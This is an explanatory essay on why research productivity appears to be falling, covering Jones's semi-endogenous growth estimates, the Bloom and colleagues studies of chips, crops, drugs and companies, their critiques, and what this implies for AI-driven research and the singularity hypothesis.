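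### Growth without more researchers

In the long run, steady growth needs a growing number of researchers. If everyone did research, the number of researchers could grow only as fast as the population. So the steady 2% growth of the last 150 years must have relied on increases that cannot continue forever.

Jones estimates how large these temporary sources were in the United States. Since 1950, income per person has grown by about 2% a year, which he divides as follows:

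| Source | Contribution per year |
|---|---|
| More people doing research, as a share of the population | 0.7 points |
| More years of schooling | 0.5 points |
| Better use of existing talent and other resources | 0.3 points |
| Population growth | 0.3 points |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 points |

Population growth is the only source of growth in income per person that can last. Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 at the end of the century, but people can't spend their whole lives at school, and graduation rates have been roughly flat since the 1990s. If the other sources ran out and population kept growing by 1% a year, income per person would grow by 0.3% a year and take about 230 years to double instead of 35.

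Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the division between the rows is uncertain. He assumes that λ/β is one third and calculates the growth of the research share from the growth that the other causes leave unexplained. This implies that research effort grew 3% a year, well below the 5.3% used above. The figure for better use of talent comes mainly from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, and some evidence from manufacturing points the other way. The theory also doesn't explain why growth stayed at about 2% a year for so long if four fifths of it came from temporary sources.

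Research effort may already be growing more slowly. According to Jones, the number of people employed in American research grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. With China and Russia included, it fell only from 3.2% to 3.0%, but it is unclear how much Chinese research in those years was catching up with existing technology rather than adding to it.

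Population growth is likely to end as well. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. A summary by the think tank IISD, *Global Population to Peak This Century*, reports a projected peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then a slow decline to 10.2 billion in 2100. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and in more than half of all countries the average is below 2.1, roughly the number that keeps a population constant.

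The ideas production function tells us how much this would matter. Suppose technology is growing by 1.7% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, and research effort switches today to one of four growth rates:

| Growth of research effort from now on | Growth of technology in 100 years | Technology in 100 years (today = 1) | In the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% a year | 1.7% a year | 5.5 | growth stays at 1.7% |
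| 1% a year | 0.5% a year | 2.1 | growth settles at 0.3% |
| None | 0.3% a year | 1.8 | growth fades towards zero |
| −1% a year | 0.1% a year | 1.6 | technology never exceeds 1.8 |

With constant research effort, the growth equation for technology has B = −β, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The growth rate halves in the first 19 years, though technology still improves without limit.

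If the number of researchers shrinks, technology approaches a ceiling. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) examines this case, in which living standards "stagnate for a population that vanishes". The ceiling exists even if ideas don't get harder to find. With Romer's β of zero and the number of researchers falling by 1% a year, technology would never exceed about 5.5 times its present level. Humanity's long-run prospects therefore look completely different depending on whether women have, on average, slightly more or slightly fewer than about two children.

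None of this has to happen soon. Jones estimates that fewer than 10 million people worldwide, or one or two in every thousand, work full time in research. As China, India and other countries grow richer, the number of researchers could rise by a factor of three or even seven. If λ/β is one third, that would eventually raise incomes by 44% or 91%. He calculates that if half the effect came within a century, it could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. Women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, and removing the barriers they face might raise annual growth by up to 0.3 percentage points over the next century.

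These reserves are large but would not last long at the old pace. At 5.3% a year, 10 million researchers would become 10 billion in about 130 years, and 10 billion is nearly the whole world population at its projected peak. Better education cannot substitute indefinitely for more researchers either. An extra year of schooling might make a researcher 5% more productive, but she gets that increase only once and spends a year of her life on it.

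Extending the 2% line to 2100 therefore means making the strong assumption that research effort will keep growing about as fast as it did in the twentieth century. The line is straight because research effort has risen roughly in step with the difficulty of research. According to the theory, growth will fade without some new source of research effort, so extrapolating steady growth is no safer than extrapolating acceleration. Davidson comes to a similar view, and considers both stagnation and growth above 30% a year plausible this century. He gives more weight to the steady trend for the next few years, because the recent data are better, and less weight the further ahead he looks.

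### Was industrialisation a single jump?

Another explanation doesn't require a broken feedback loop. If Garfinkel is right that the centuries around the industrial revolution were a single transition, growth sped up while farming economies became industrial and stopped speeding up once that change was complete. On this view, 2% is the steady growth rate of an industrial economy, and the demographic transition didn't interrupt hyperbolic growth because growth had never been hyperbolic.

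The modern estimate of β, 3.1, gives this view some support. Growth in Kremer's model of the Malthusian past is hyperbolic only while β is below about 3. At 3.1, B is −0.03, so population growth would not have accelerated. A defender of the loop can reply that a number measured in modern laboratories need not apply to farmers improving a plough, or that Kremer's model is too simple because it leaves out capital. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that we can't explain both the ancient acceleration and the modern steadiness with the same equation and constants just by switching off population growth.

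The single jump also doesn't explain why an industrial economy needed several times as many researchers to keep growing at the same speed. Even if there was a single jump, the obvious answer is again that growth will slow down when the number of researchers stops rising.

The two accounts disagree more about what could make growth speed up again. The feedback loop could restart with anything that does research and becomes more plentiful as output rises, and children are only one possibility.

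## How much more research does each gain take than it used to?

Constant research productivity can still be defended against Jones's count of scientists and engineers if the added researchers were spread over more products. Suppose an economy has 100 researchers and 10 products, with ten people working on each. Later it has 1,000 researchers and 100 products. Each product still has ten people working on it and can keep improving at the same rate. The number of researchers has grown tenfold and growth is no faster, even though ideas are no harder to find. Several economists built models of this kind in the late 1990s, and national totals alone cannot refute them.

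A test has to follow individual products for decades and count the researchers working on each one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Bloom and colleagues first circulated in 2017 and published in 2020, did this for computer chips, four crops, new drugs, cancer and heart disease, and several hundred companies. In nearly every case, research effort rose steeply while the outcome grew no faster than before.

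### From budgets to researchers

Companies and governments usually record what they spend on research, not how many people of what ability worked on a given problem. Bloom and colleagues therefore calculate two ratios:

research effort = research spending / wage of skilled workers

research productivity = growth rate of the outcome / research effort

A laboratory that spends $10 million a year when a skilled worker earns $50,000 has a research effort of 200, the number of such workers its budget could pay for. If decades later it spends $40 million a year and the wage is $100,000, its effort is 400. If its product improved by 2% a year in both periods, its research productivity has halved.

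"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides research spending by a wage, the average income of American men with at least four years of college. Correcting the spending only for inflation could make ideas seem harder to find when they are not. Suppose research turns goods into technology, so that dA/dt = a·R, where A is the level of technology, R is the quantity of goods that goes into research and a is a constant. If output is proportional to technology and research takes a fixed share of output, R grows exactly as fast as A. Growth is then steady with a fixed workforce, as in Romer's model, but R keeps rising, so growth divided by R falls even though ideas are no harder to find. Wages also rise as fast as A, so R divided by the wage stays constant, correctly showing that steady growth takes no more research effort than before.

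Using the wage also partly adjusts for any decline in the ability of new researchers. If the best researchers get jobs first, later recruits should earn less and so add less to measured effort.

The outcome is always a percentage growth rate, except in the medical cases. An "idea" here is whatever raises the outcome by a fixed percentage, and Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" If a crop's yield rises by the same number of bushels every year, its percentage growth falls. Some economists would not call that a decline, according to an essay published by the OECD. But the percentage is the right measure for judging whether exponential growth can continue.

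### Moore's law, step by step

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It had held for more than four decades when Bloom and colleagues examined it, so the calculation was unusually simple.

1. A doubling every two years is growth of (ln 2)/2, or about 35% a year. (This is the rate at any given moment. Over a full year it compounds to 41%.)
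2. Research effort was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971.
3. Set effort in 1971 at 1. Research productivity was then 35/1 = 35 in 1971 and 35/18, or about 1.9, in 2014.
4. A fall by a factor of slightly more than 18 over 43 years is a fall of 6.8% a year, which halves research productivity about every ten years.

If researchers had remained as productive as they were in 1971, the eighteenfold increase in their number would have made chip density grow eighteen times as fast, doubling every six weeks.

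The growth rate in this calculation is partly an assumption, because Bloom and colleagues treat it as constant throughout. They point out that any recent slowing of Moore's law would make the fall in research productivity steeper.

The research effort is harder to measure. Bloom and colleagues add up the research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. They include early companies such as Fairchild, because leaving them out would make effort seem to grow too fast. Many of the companies also do research unrelated to chip density, so Bloom and colleagues adjust each budget using the share of the company's patents that concern semiconductors. At Intel, that share was 75% in 1970 and 8% in 2010.

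Research effort across the industry rose by a factor of 8 to 26, and research productivity fell by 4.8% to 7.6% a year, depending on how strictly such corrections are applied. Intel's own effort rose by a factor of 347, but mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research. The figure of 18 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but research productivity fell substantially even on the lowest estimate.

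Chip designers also benefit from discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, and these budgets don't include the cost of those discoveries. The omission makes chip research look more productive than it is. It could create a false decline in productivity only if the benefit had been greater in the 1970s than later, and Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that it was.

### The whole American economy

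For the United States as a whole, the outcome is growth in total factor productivity, averaged over each decade. The spending figures come from the national accounts category for investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films.

From the 1930s to the period 2000–2014, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. The rise in effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and slower productivity growth for the remaining factor of about 1.8. Research productivity rose slightly from the 1980s to the 1990s because productivity growth recovered strongly.

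The measure of research oddly includes films and pop songs, but the result doesn't depend on them. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) shows that the series is very similar to a plain count of full-time researchers in the United States, which can also be made without wage data.

Research productivity has also declined in the national figures, which include whatever growth new technologies brought. Studies of single products could not settle whether it had declined across the economy. Research productivity could fall for each technology as it matures but hold up overall because people keep inventing new ones, as when electric power took over from steam and the semiconductor from the vacuum tube.

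Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that research on entirely new products could be as productive as ever if the number of people inventing them has stayed constant and the whole increase in research effort has gone into improving old products. They consider this unlikely because they know of no model in which the number of such inventors stays fixed as the population grows.

The best-known conclusion of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. This number comes from a 5.3% annual fall in research productivity, the rate in the summary table of the 2017 version. At the 5.1% given elsewhere, the doubling time would be nearly 14 years.

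Actual effort grew more slowly, at 4.3% a year, doubling about every 16 years, so productivity growth slipped. The required doubling time of 13 years also depends on the growth rate being sustained. In the ideas production function, difficulty rises with the level of technology rather than with the date, so sustaining half the growth would require doubling effort only half as often, about every 27 years.

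### Why chips have the lowest β

Apart from one anomalous result for cotton, chips are the study's mildest case of ideas getting harder to find with each gain, even though research productivity has fallen faster for chips than for the economy as a whole.

The ideas production function shows why. With λ = 1, research productivity is δ/A^β. It therefore falls at β times the growth rate of A, and we can find β by dividing one measured rate by the other:

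β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of the outcome

| | Chip density, 1971–2014 | US economy, 1930s to 2000–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the outcome | 35% a year | 1.6% a year |
| Fall in research productivity | 6.8% a year | 5.1% a year |
| β | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Doublings of the outcome in the period | about 21.5 | about 1.7 |
| Effort needed for the same growth after each doubling | 1.14 times as much | 8.6 times as much |

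Each doubling of chip density raised the effort needed for the next one by about 14.4%, which compounds to a factor of 18 over 21.5 doublings. In the wider economy, research became 41 times less productive over fewer than two doublings of technology.

Chip research became harder so fast because chips improved so fast, which happened because companies kept hiring more people to work on them. Bloom and colleagues suggest demand explains the hiring. Better chips are useful in almost every industry, so it was worth paying for them even as each improvement cost more.

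If the industry had kept its research at the 1971 level, then with β at 0.2, chip density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of about three millionfold. It would still have been growing by around 9% a year, which is slow for chips but very fast by most other standards.

The β of 0.2 for chips is not entirely comparable with the β of 3.1 for the economy, because β depends on the outcome we choose. If a chip's usefulness rose only with the square root of its transistor count, usefulness would grow half as fast as density and β would double, but only to 0.4. The online appendix has a better check, which replaces transistor counts with total factor productivity in the semiconductor industry from 1975 to 2011. β is then 0.3 with either of two alternative wage series, so it is still much lower for chips than for the whole economy when both are measured by total factor productivity.

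The summary table in the 2017 version has 3.4 instead of 3.1, and the appendix has 2.5 and 2.6, again with the alternative wage series. Bloom and colleagues tried these series because more Americans now go to college, so the average graduate may be less exceptional than before. Graduates' average pay would then understate how much the cost of an equally able researcher has risen, and make research effort seem to grow faster than it did. One series adds a percentage point to wage growth every year as a rough correction, and the other replaces the wage with national income per person. The appendix results imply that technology grew by between 1.6% and 1.7% a year, and dividing the original fall of 5.1% by the lower implied rate gives 3.1.

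The modern estimates range from 2.5 to 3.4, which includes 3, the value at which growth in Kremer's Malthusian model stops being hyperbolic. So we can't tell from them whether his loop would have sped growth up, though the range is narrow enough for most purposes.

All these values assume that λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers make twice the progress. Bloom and colleagues also try λ = 3/4, and research productivity still falls, but more slowly. When the outcome grows at a constant rate, as chip density did, lowering λ by a quarter also lowers β by a quarter, so λ/β stays the same. That ratio determines long-run growth in the semi-endogenous theory, and the data are much more informative about it than about either number alone.

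### Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat

American farmers roughly doubled their yields per acre of all four crops between 1960 and 2015, an average growth rate of about 1.5% a year. Bloom and colleagues smooth the yield data to reduce the effect of weather, then compare yield growth with public and private research spending from 1969 to 2009. One version counts only research on improving seeds through cross-breeding and genetic modification. The other also counts research on protecting crops, including herbicides and pesticides.

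| Crop | Effort, seeds only | Research productivity per year | β | Effort with crop protection | Research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | × 23.0 | −9.9% | 7.2 | × 5.3 | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Soybeans | × 23.4 | −7.3% | 6.3 | × 7.3 | −4.4% | 3.8 |
| Cotton | × 10.6 | −3.4% | 2.5 | × 1.7 | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| Wheat | × 6.1 | −6.1% | 6.8 | × 2.0 | −3.3% | 3.7 |

Bloom and colleagues write in the abstract of their published article that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look", but their own results include an exception. Cotton research became more productive if research on crop protection is counted, because by that measure effort rose by only 70% while yield growth increased.

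The second version seems fairer. A farmer's yield depends on pests and weeds as well as seeds, so research on all three should count. The four values of β in the second version average 2.8, close to the figure for the whole economy, while the seeds-only values average 5.7. A single β can therefore depend heavily on which research we count as relevant.

The appendix also covers agriculture as a whole, with total factor productivity as the outcome. With the extra percentage point of wage growth, β is 1.6 if only American research counts (1970–2007) and 2.7 if research worldwide counts (1980–2010).

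### New drugs and years of life

An obvious measure of pharmaceutical research output is the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. That number shows little trend, although 2014 and 2015 were among the best years. Bloom and colleagues count a steady flow of new drugs as steady progress. Even by that standard, research productivity fell by 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015, as effort rose by 6.0% a year. Productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but it then recovered somewhat, so the total decline up to 2014 was a factor of 5.

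Counting drugs gives a breakthrough the same weight as a marginal improvement. To measure patients' gains more closely, Bloom and colleagues estimate the years of life saved when a disease's death rate falls. They multiply the disease's share of all deaths, the average years of life lost per death from it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. For example, if a disease causes a quarter of all deaths and each one takes away ten years of life, a 4% fall in its death rate saves 0.25 × 10 × 0.04 = 0.1 years per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people.

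The outcome here is again measured in years, not as a growth rate. American life expectancy has risen by a fairly constant 1.8 years per decade since 1950, so steady progress in medicine has been linear rather than exponential.

Spending on a single disease is hard to isolate, so the measure of research effort is the number of scientific publications about the disease or, more narrowly, the number about clinical trials. Publications therefore measure research input here, although other studies often use them to measure output.

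| Disease | Publications | Research productivity per year | Clinical trials | Research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | × 3.5 | −0.6% | × 14.1 | −5.1% |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | × 5.9 | −6.8% | × 16.3 | −10.1% |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | × 5.1 | −3.7% | × 24.2 | −7.2% |

For all cancers together, the result depends almost entirely on how research effort is measured. When it is measured by the number of all publications, research productivity hardly fell, and at that rate it would take over a century to halve.

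Cancer research also became more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s, and then its productivity dropped sharply. In 1985, each publication about a clinical trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. Research in a field can evidently get easier for a while, perhaps after a new method arrives, and a single constant β cannot represent that. Bloom and colleagues don't calculate β for the medical cases because it would depend on the units they used to measure health.

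These are the weakest of the product studies, because scientists publish more papers than they used to for reasons that have little to do with effort, and death rates also fall when people stop smoking.

### Companies in three countries

Chips, crops and cancer might be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues also look at companies listed on American stock exchanges. They start with 15,128 companies that reported research spending at some point after 1980, and compare each company's average growth in a decade with its research effort in that decade. They leave out decades in which a company shrank, reasoning that innovation does not make companies smaller.

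For 469 companies with sales data over three decades, research effort grew by 6.7% a year and research productivity fell by 11.1% a year. β, calculated as before, is 1.1. Research productivity fell by 9.2% a year when the outcome is stock market value, 14.5% when it is employment and 4.5% when it is sales per worker. Among the 469 companies, research productivity rose at 12% and was roughly constant at about 4%. Bloom and colleagues drop decades of decline, which could distort the comparison. When they keep these decades and set their growth to 1%, the average fall barely changes, to 10.3% a year.

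*A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) repeats the company calculation for Germany and China to test whether the decline in US research productivity is only a return to normal. The United States has been the technological leader since the Second World War and grew exceptionally fast in the decades after it.

Their German data come from an annual innovation survey and cover 1992 to 2017. Unlike the American data, they include many small businesses, but only between 230 and 1,317 companies answered for long enough to be useful.

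| Outcome, German companies | Research effort per year | Research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +3.8% | −7.8% |
| Employment | +2.8% | −7.0% |
| Sales per worker | +1.5% | −2.4% |
| Sales of new products | +4.9% | −3.7% |

Research productivity falls by an average of 5.2% a year, so it halves in a little over 13 years. This is almost exactly the rate for the American economy as a whole, but the match is partly chance. The four German figures range from 2.4% to 7.8%, and the figures for American companies, which are the like-for-like comparison, are mostly larger.

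For China, Boeing and Hünermund use companies listed on the domestic stock market between 2001 and 2019. Their research effort grew by 21% to 24% a year, and their research productivity fell by an average of 23.8% a year, a rate that would halve it every three years. Only 40% of the companies did any research in the first decade, against 91% in the second, and much of China's earlier growth had come from investment in factories and equipment. When a company that has grown almost without research opens its first laboratory, its ratio of growth to research falls, so the 23.8% figure does not measure how fast ideas run out. Between the early and the late 2010s the fall was only 7.3% a year, which Boeing and Hünermund take as a sign that China is converging with the leading economies.

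In the chip study, the whole fall in research productivity came from rising effort, because chip density was assumed to grow at a constant rate. In the company studies, part of the fall came from slower sales growth. Among the American companies, effort grew by 6.7% a year while research productivity fell by 11.1%, so slower sales growth accounted for about two fifths of the fall. In the German sales figures, it accounted for about half. Sales growth can slow for reasons unrelated to how hard ideas are to find, such as a company ageing, losing customers to a rival or selling into a weak economy.

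## What else could explain the rise in research effort?

Nobody can measure directly how hard ideas are to find, so Bloom and colleagues divide growth by research effort and interpret the fall in that ratio as a rise in difficulty. But research spending shows up in growth figures only after companies hire researchers, the researchers have ideas, other people turn the ideas into products, and statisticians estimate how much better the products are. A problem at any of these steps could lower the ratio, even if ideas were as easy to find as ever.

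### More products, each improving as before

The models that spread researchers over a growing number of products are known as second-wave growth models. Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt, and Elias Dinopoulos with Peter Thompson published the first of them in 1998 and 1999. The mechanism fits in one equation:

growth rate of one product's quality = α·S/N

Growth stays steady as the number of researchers rises if the number of products rises just as fast. *Growth without Scale Effects* (Young 1998) explains why it would. A larger market raises the profits that successful inventors can earn, so more people try to invent things, and they may come up with different solutions to similar problems.

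The eighteenfold decline that Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips is a decline in α itself. That rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which any product can improve at a constant rate forever.

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, accept this result and argue that growth can survive it. Film cameras improved until there was little left to improve, and then the digital camera gave engineers sensors and software to work on. Their model turns this into a cycle:

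1. A new company invents a product, which always takes the same amount of labour. The product starts at 87% of the average quality of everything on the market.
2. The company improves it until, at some random moment, further improvement becomes impossible. This happens after a little over four years on average.
3. Other products keep improving. Once this one has fallen back to 87% of the average, the company closes.

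Ideas run out for each product, but the economy keeps growing by 2% a year. If population growth fell from 1% to zero, growth in income per person would drop only to 1.78%, whereas in semi-endogenous theory it would decline towards zero.

This explanation depends almost entirely on its first step, which assumes that a new product inherits most of the quality that earlier products built up, and that inventing it never takes more labour than before. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that if new products started at a fixed quality instead, improvements would disappear whenever a company closed, and lasting growth would again require a growing population. They cite evidence that newer American factories start out more productive than older ones did, and that the number of companies rises with population. This evidence shows that newcomers benefit from past progress, but it is less informative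 about the labour needed to invent a new kind of product, because most new companies don't invent one.

The economist Philip Trammell describes a stranger problem in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. Suppose 100 researchers work on 100 products, each of which improves by 2% a year. If we abandon 90 of the products and move everyone to the other ten, those improve by 20% a year. The models assume that a large enough supply of the remaining products can make up for the lost variety, so people soon end up better off. Abandoning more products speeds up growth further, and in almost all of these models an economy that did so fast enough could reach infinite output in as short a time as we like. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) calculates that cutting variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as a roughly hundredfold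 rise in living standards. It is hard to believe that every government and large company has overlooked a gain this large.

Trammell finds that only Young's model avoids the problem. It assumes that extra researchers hardly speed up work on any one product, so moving them gains little. This is plausible up to a point, since no team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. But the 2026 paper considers returns that low "empirically questionable".

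The two versions have different consequences if AI takes over research. In the version with Young's assumption, each product can improve only so fast, no matter how many AI researchers work on it. Robots could still build more robots, and better methods would let them do so ever faster. Output would then grow at best double-exponentially: the growth rate itself would rise exponentially, but output would not become infinite in finite time. In the other version, AI researchers could produce hyperbolic growth if they coordinated well enough to concentrate on a few products, even if there were no more of them than there were human researchers generations ago. Trammell thinks this is much less plausible. His best guess is that research productivity has fallen mostly, but not entirely, because ideas have become harder to find.

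### Growth that the statistics miss

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If this year's phone costs the same as last year's but takes better photographs, the growth figures miss the improvement unless statisticians adjust the index for the better camera. New goods are even harder to account for because they have no earlier price to compare with.

Measurement error could explain the whole decline only if it were very large. If American research productivity had stayed constant since the 1930s instead of falling 41-fold, and the figures for the 1930s are right, true productivity growth in 2000–2014 would have been 41 times the measured rate. With measured growth of 1% a year, that would be 41% a year.

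A modest error in measured growth matters more than this suggests, because it changes β. Suppose measured growth fell from 1.8% to 1% a year, but true growth was one percentage point higher every year. Research productivity would still have fallen 32-fold, instead of 41-fold. But average growth would have been 2.6% a year instead of 1.6%, so each doubling of technology would have taken less extra research than the measured figures imply, and β would be about 1.8 instead of 3.1.

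Price indices can't explain the results for chips and crops, because those outcomes are counted in transistors or bushels. But these counts also miss some improvements. Bloom and colleagues mention that chip designers have recently shifted their focus from speed to saving energy, and a transistor count doesn't measure energy savings.

Real output may also not measure technology at all. Anson Ho summarises Trammell's *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026) as showing that technology could in principle speed up by many orders of magnitude while growth in real GDP hardly changed. If so, the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find would be weaker, and an AI boom might never show up as measured growth of 30% a year.

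### Were the researchers counted correctly?

An engineer who tinkers with machines on a factory floor isn't counted in any research budget. If the company moves her to a laboratory, her salary becomes research spending, although she does the same work. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they could have found a false decline in research productivity if early records left out research that later records include. But for chip research not to have grown at all between 1971 and 2014, the 1971 figures would have to omit 94% of the research done that year.

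Payroll records provide a partial check on whether companies relabelled other spending as research. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, add up the wages American companies paid in their research laboratories. From the late 1970s to 2012–2016, these wages rose about as fast as reported research spending, which grew 2.9-fold after inflation, while total payroll did not quite double. Relabelled budgets therefore cannot account for much of the increase unless companies also relabelled whole workplaces.

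The blog Nintil rechecked the chip figures by counting only the manufacturer TSMC and the companies that supply chip-making equipment, since these are the companies that fit more transistors onto a chip. Their research effort rose about eightfold from 1995 to 2015. With chip density growing by 35% a year, that gives a β of 0.3, close to the original 0.2. Correcting for consumer prices instead of wages makes little difference.

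Nintil also notes that Intel accounts for much of the industry's research spending. Intel increased its research budget 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD increased its own only 2.4-fold and later improved its processors faster. Some of the apparent difficulty may therefore be due to Intel's inefficiency. But the comparison overstates AMD's efficiency, because TSMC makes AMD's chips and AMD may have learned from Intel's work.

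The average ability of researchers could also have fallen. If the people best suited to research go into it first, each expansion brings in less suitable ones. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 model by Ekerdt and Wu in which this lowers research productivity only while the share of workers doing research is rising. Measuring research effort by spending corrects for the fall in ability if pay follows ability. Nintil finds that assumption reasonable for industry but doubts it for universities.

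Researchers may also spend less of their time on research. Trammell mentions a theory that rent-seeking absorbs the extra effort, and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison's suggestion that red tape and changes in culture have made researchers less productive. Spending data don't show whether a scientist is stuck on a problem or filling in forms.

Other evidence does suggest that research is getting harder. The economist Benjamin Jones found that the age at which inventors obtain their first patent has risen, and that research teams have grown. We would expect both if people have more to learn before they can add anything new.

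### Ideas that do not become growth

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas might just be harder to sell. Fort and colleagues test something close to this by splitting the ratio of growth to research into two parts, how many ideas a company gets from its research and how much growth it gets from those ideas.

They use patents to count ideas. They used Census records to assemble data on nearly all private American employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021, and matched 92% of American patent records to a company. The company study by Bloom and colleagues covered only publicly listed companies, whose share of American patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period.

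Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about 50%. They fell slightly among listed companies, which may help explain why earlier studies found a decline. Extra research also became more productive. When a company raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.5% at the start of the period and 4.6% at the end.

A count of patents would be misleading if companies now patent trivial things. Fort and colleagues therefore also count citations by other companies and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both rose relative to research spending, although breakthroughs surged during the computer and internet boom and then dropped sharply. Patents also miss the many inventions that companies keep secret. ITIF's *Innovative Resources Moving to Large Firms Isn't Reason for Slowed Productivity Growth*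 (2025) adds that patents mostly record new products rather than better ways of making things.

Nor did patents lose their connection with growth. In the late 1970s, a company whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker over five years. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. Using a related calculation for total sales, Fort and colleagues divide the growth of patenting companies as follows, in percentage points per five-year period:

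| Period | Growth in sales | Predicted from patents | Predicted from employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1992 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

(Rounding means that some rows don't add up exactly, and new data on finance companies inflate the figures for 1987–1992.)

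After 2007, patents still predict some growth, but everything else reduces it. Fort and colleagues suspect that companies now learn less from each other's ideas. Companies with more than 10,000 employees held 59% of breakthrough patents in the 1990s and about 70% in the 2010s, and they may have become better at keeping rivals out. Fort and colleagues suggest this explanation for further research and do not test it with their data.

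The patent column is also hard to reconcile with the paper's title, because research spending nearly tripled but the growth predicted from patents did not rise. Fort and colleagues point out that more new patents each year need not make the stock of patents grow faster.

Their result can fit with falling research productivity under the ideas production function. With λ = 1, the number of new ideas per researcher is proportional to A^(1−β), while the growth rate per researcher is proportional to A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the stock of ideas doubles, each researcher finds 41% more ideas, but the growth rate per researcher falls by 29%. When patents are the measure of technology, more patents per dollar are therefore evidence that β is below 1, but they don't show that it is zero.

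We also can't compare that β directly with the 3.1 for the whole economy, which is based on productivity. If the stock of patents grows by 10% and productivity by only 3.7%, a β of 0.5 for patents becomes 0.5/0.37, or about 1.4, for productivity. With the earlier figure of 1.2%, it becomes about 4. This conversion is rough because data on single companies leave out what other companies learn from a patent. But it shows that the two studies conflict much less than their titles do.

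A company may also need more research just to keep up with competitors who are doing more of it, so research could benefit companies without making the economy grow faster. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025), a study of manufacturing, finds that the effect of research on productivity rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It also concludes that the results of research become obsolete sooner, and finds that technological rivalry has grown.

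### What AI researchers would run into

AIs doing research would face some of these problems and avoid others. If ideas are getting harder to find, the next improvement is as hard for an AI as for a person of equal ability, and progress takes more and more AIs. If the decline came from less able recruits, AI would largely avoid it, since a copy of a good AI researcher is as good as the original. If the cause was red tape, AIs could handle the paperwork, but they would face the same regulatory waiting periods as people.

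If the statistics understate growth, research would still get harder for AI, but less steeply. If they miss one percentage point of growth a year, technology could double with about 3.6 times as much research effort instead of 8.6 times.

With the cycle of new products, AI would also face steep difficulty within each product. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, income per person grows by 1.78% a year plus about 0.22 points for every percentage point of workforce growth. In semi-endogenous theory, with λ/β at one third, it grows by 0.33 points for every percentage point of workforce growth, and doesn't grow without it. The theories differ on whether growth needs more researchers, but differ much less on how much growth a faster-growing supply of researchers would add.

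The outlook changes most if companies have become worse at turning ideas into growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, observes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding enough researchers would bring back rapid growth. If the obstacle is instead that large companies keep rivals from using their ideas, AI could produce many patents without raising output much, even if its research never got harder.

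## Can growth run away if ideas keep getting harder to find?

If each idea takes more work than the last, progress seems bound to slow down no matter who does the work. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) raises this objection to the claim that self-improving AI would soon leave people far behind. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The fish near the surface are easy to fool, and once they are gone, every catch takes longer.

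In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad also cites the eighteenfold fall in research productivity for computer chips, and takes it as a sign that AI research will become less productive too. He argues that people who predict runaway progress need much better evidence than they have offered, though he does not claim that it is impossible.

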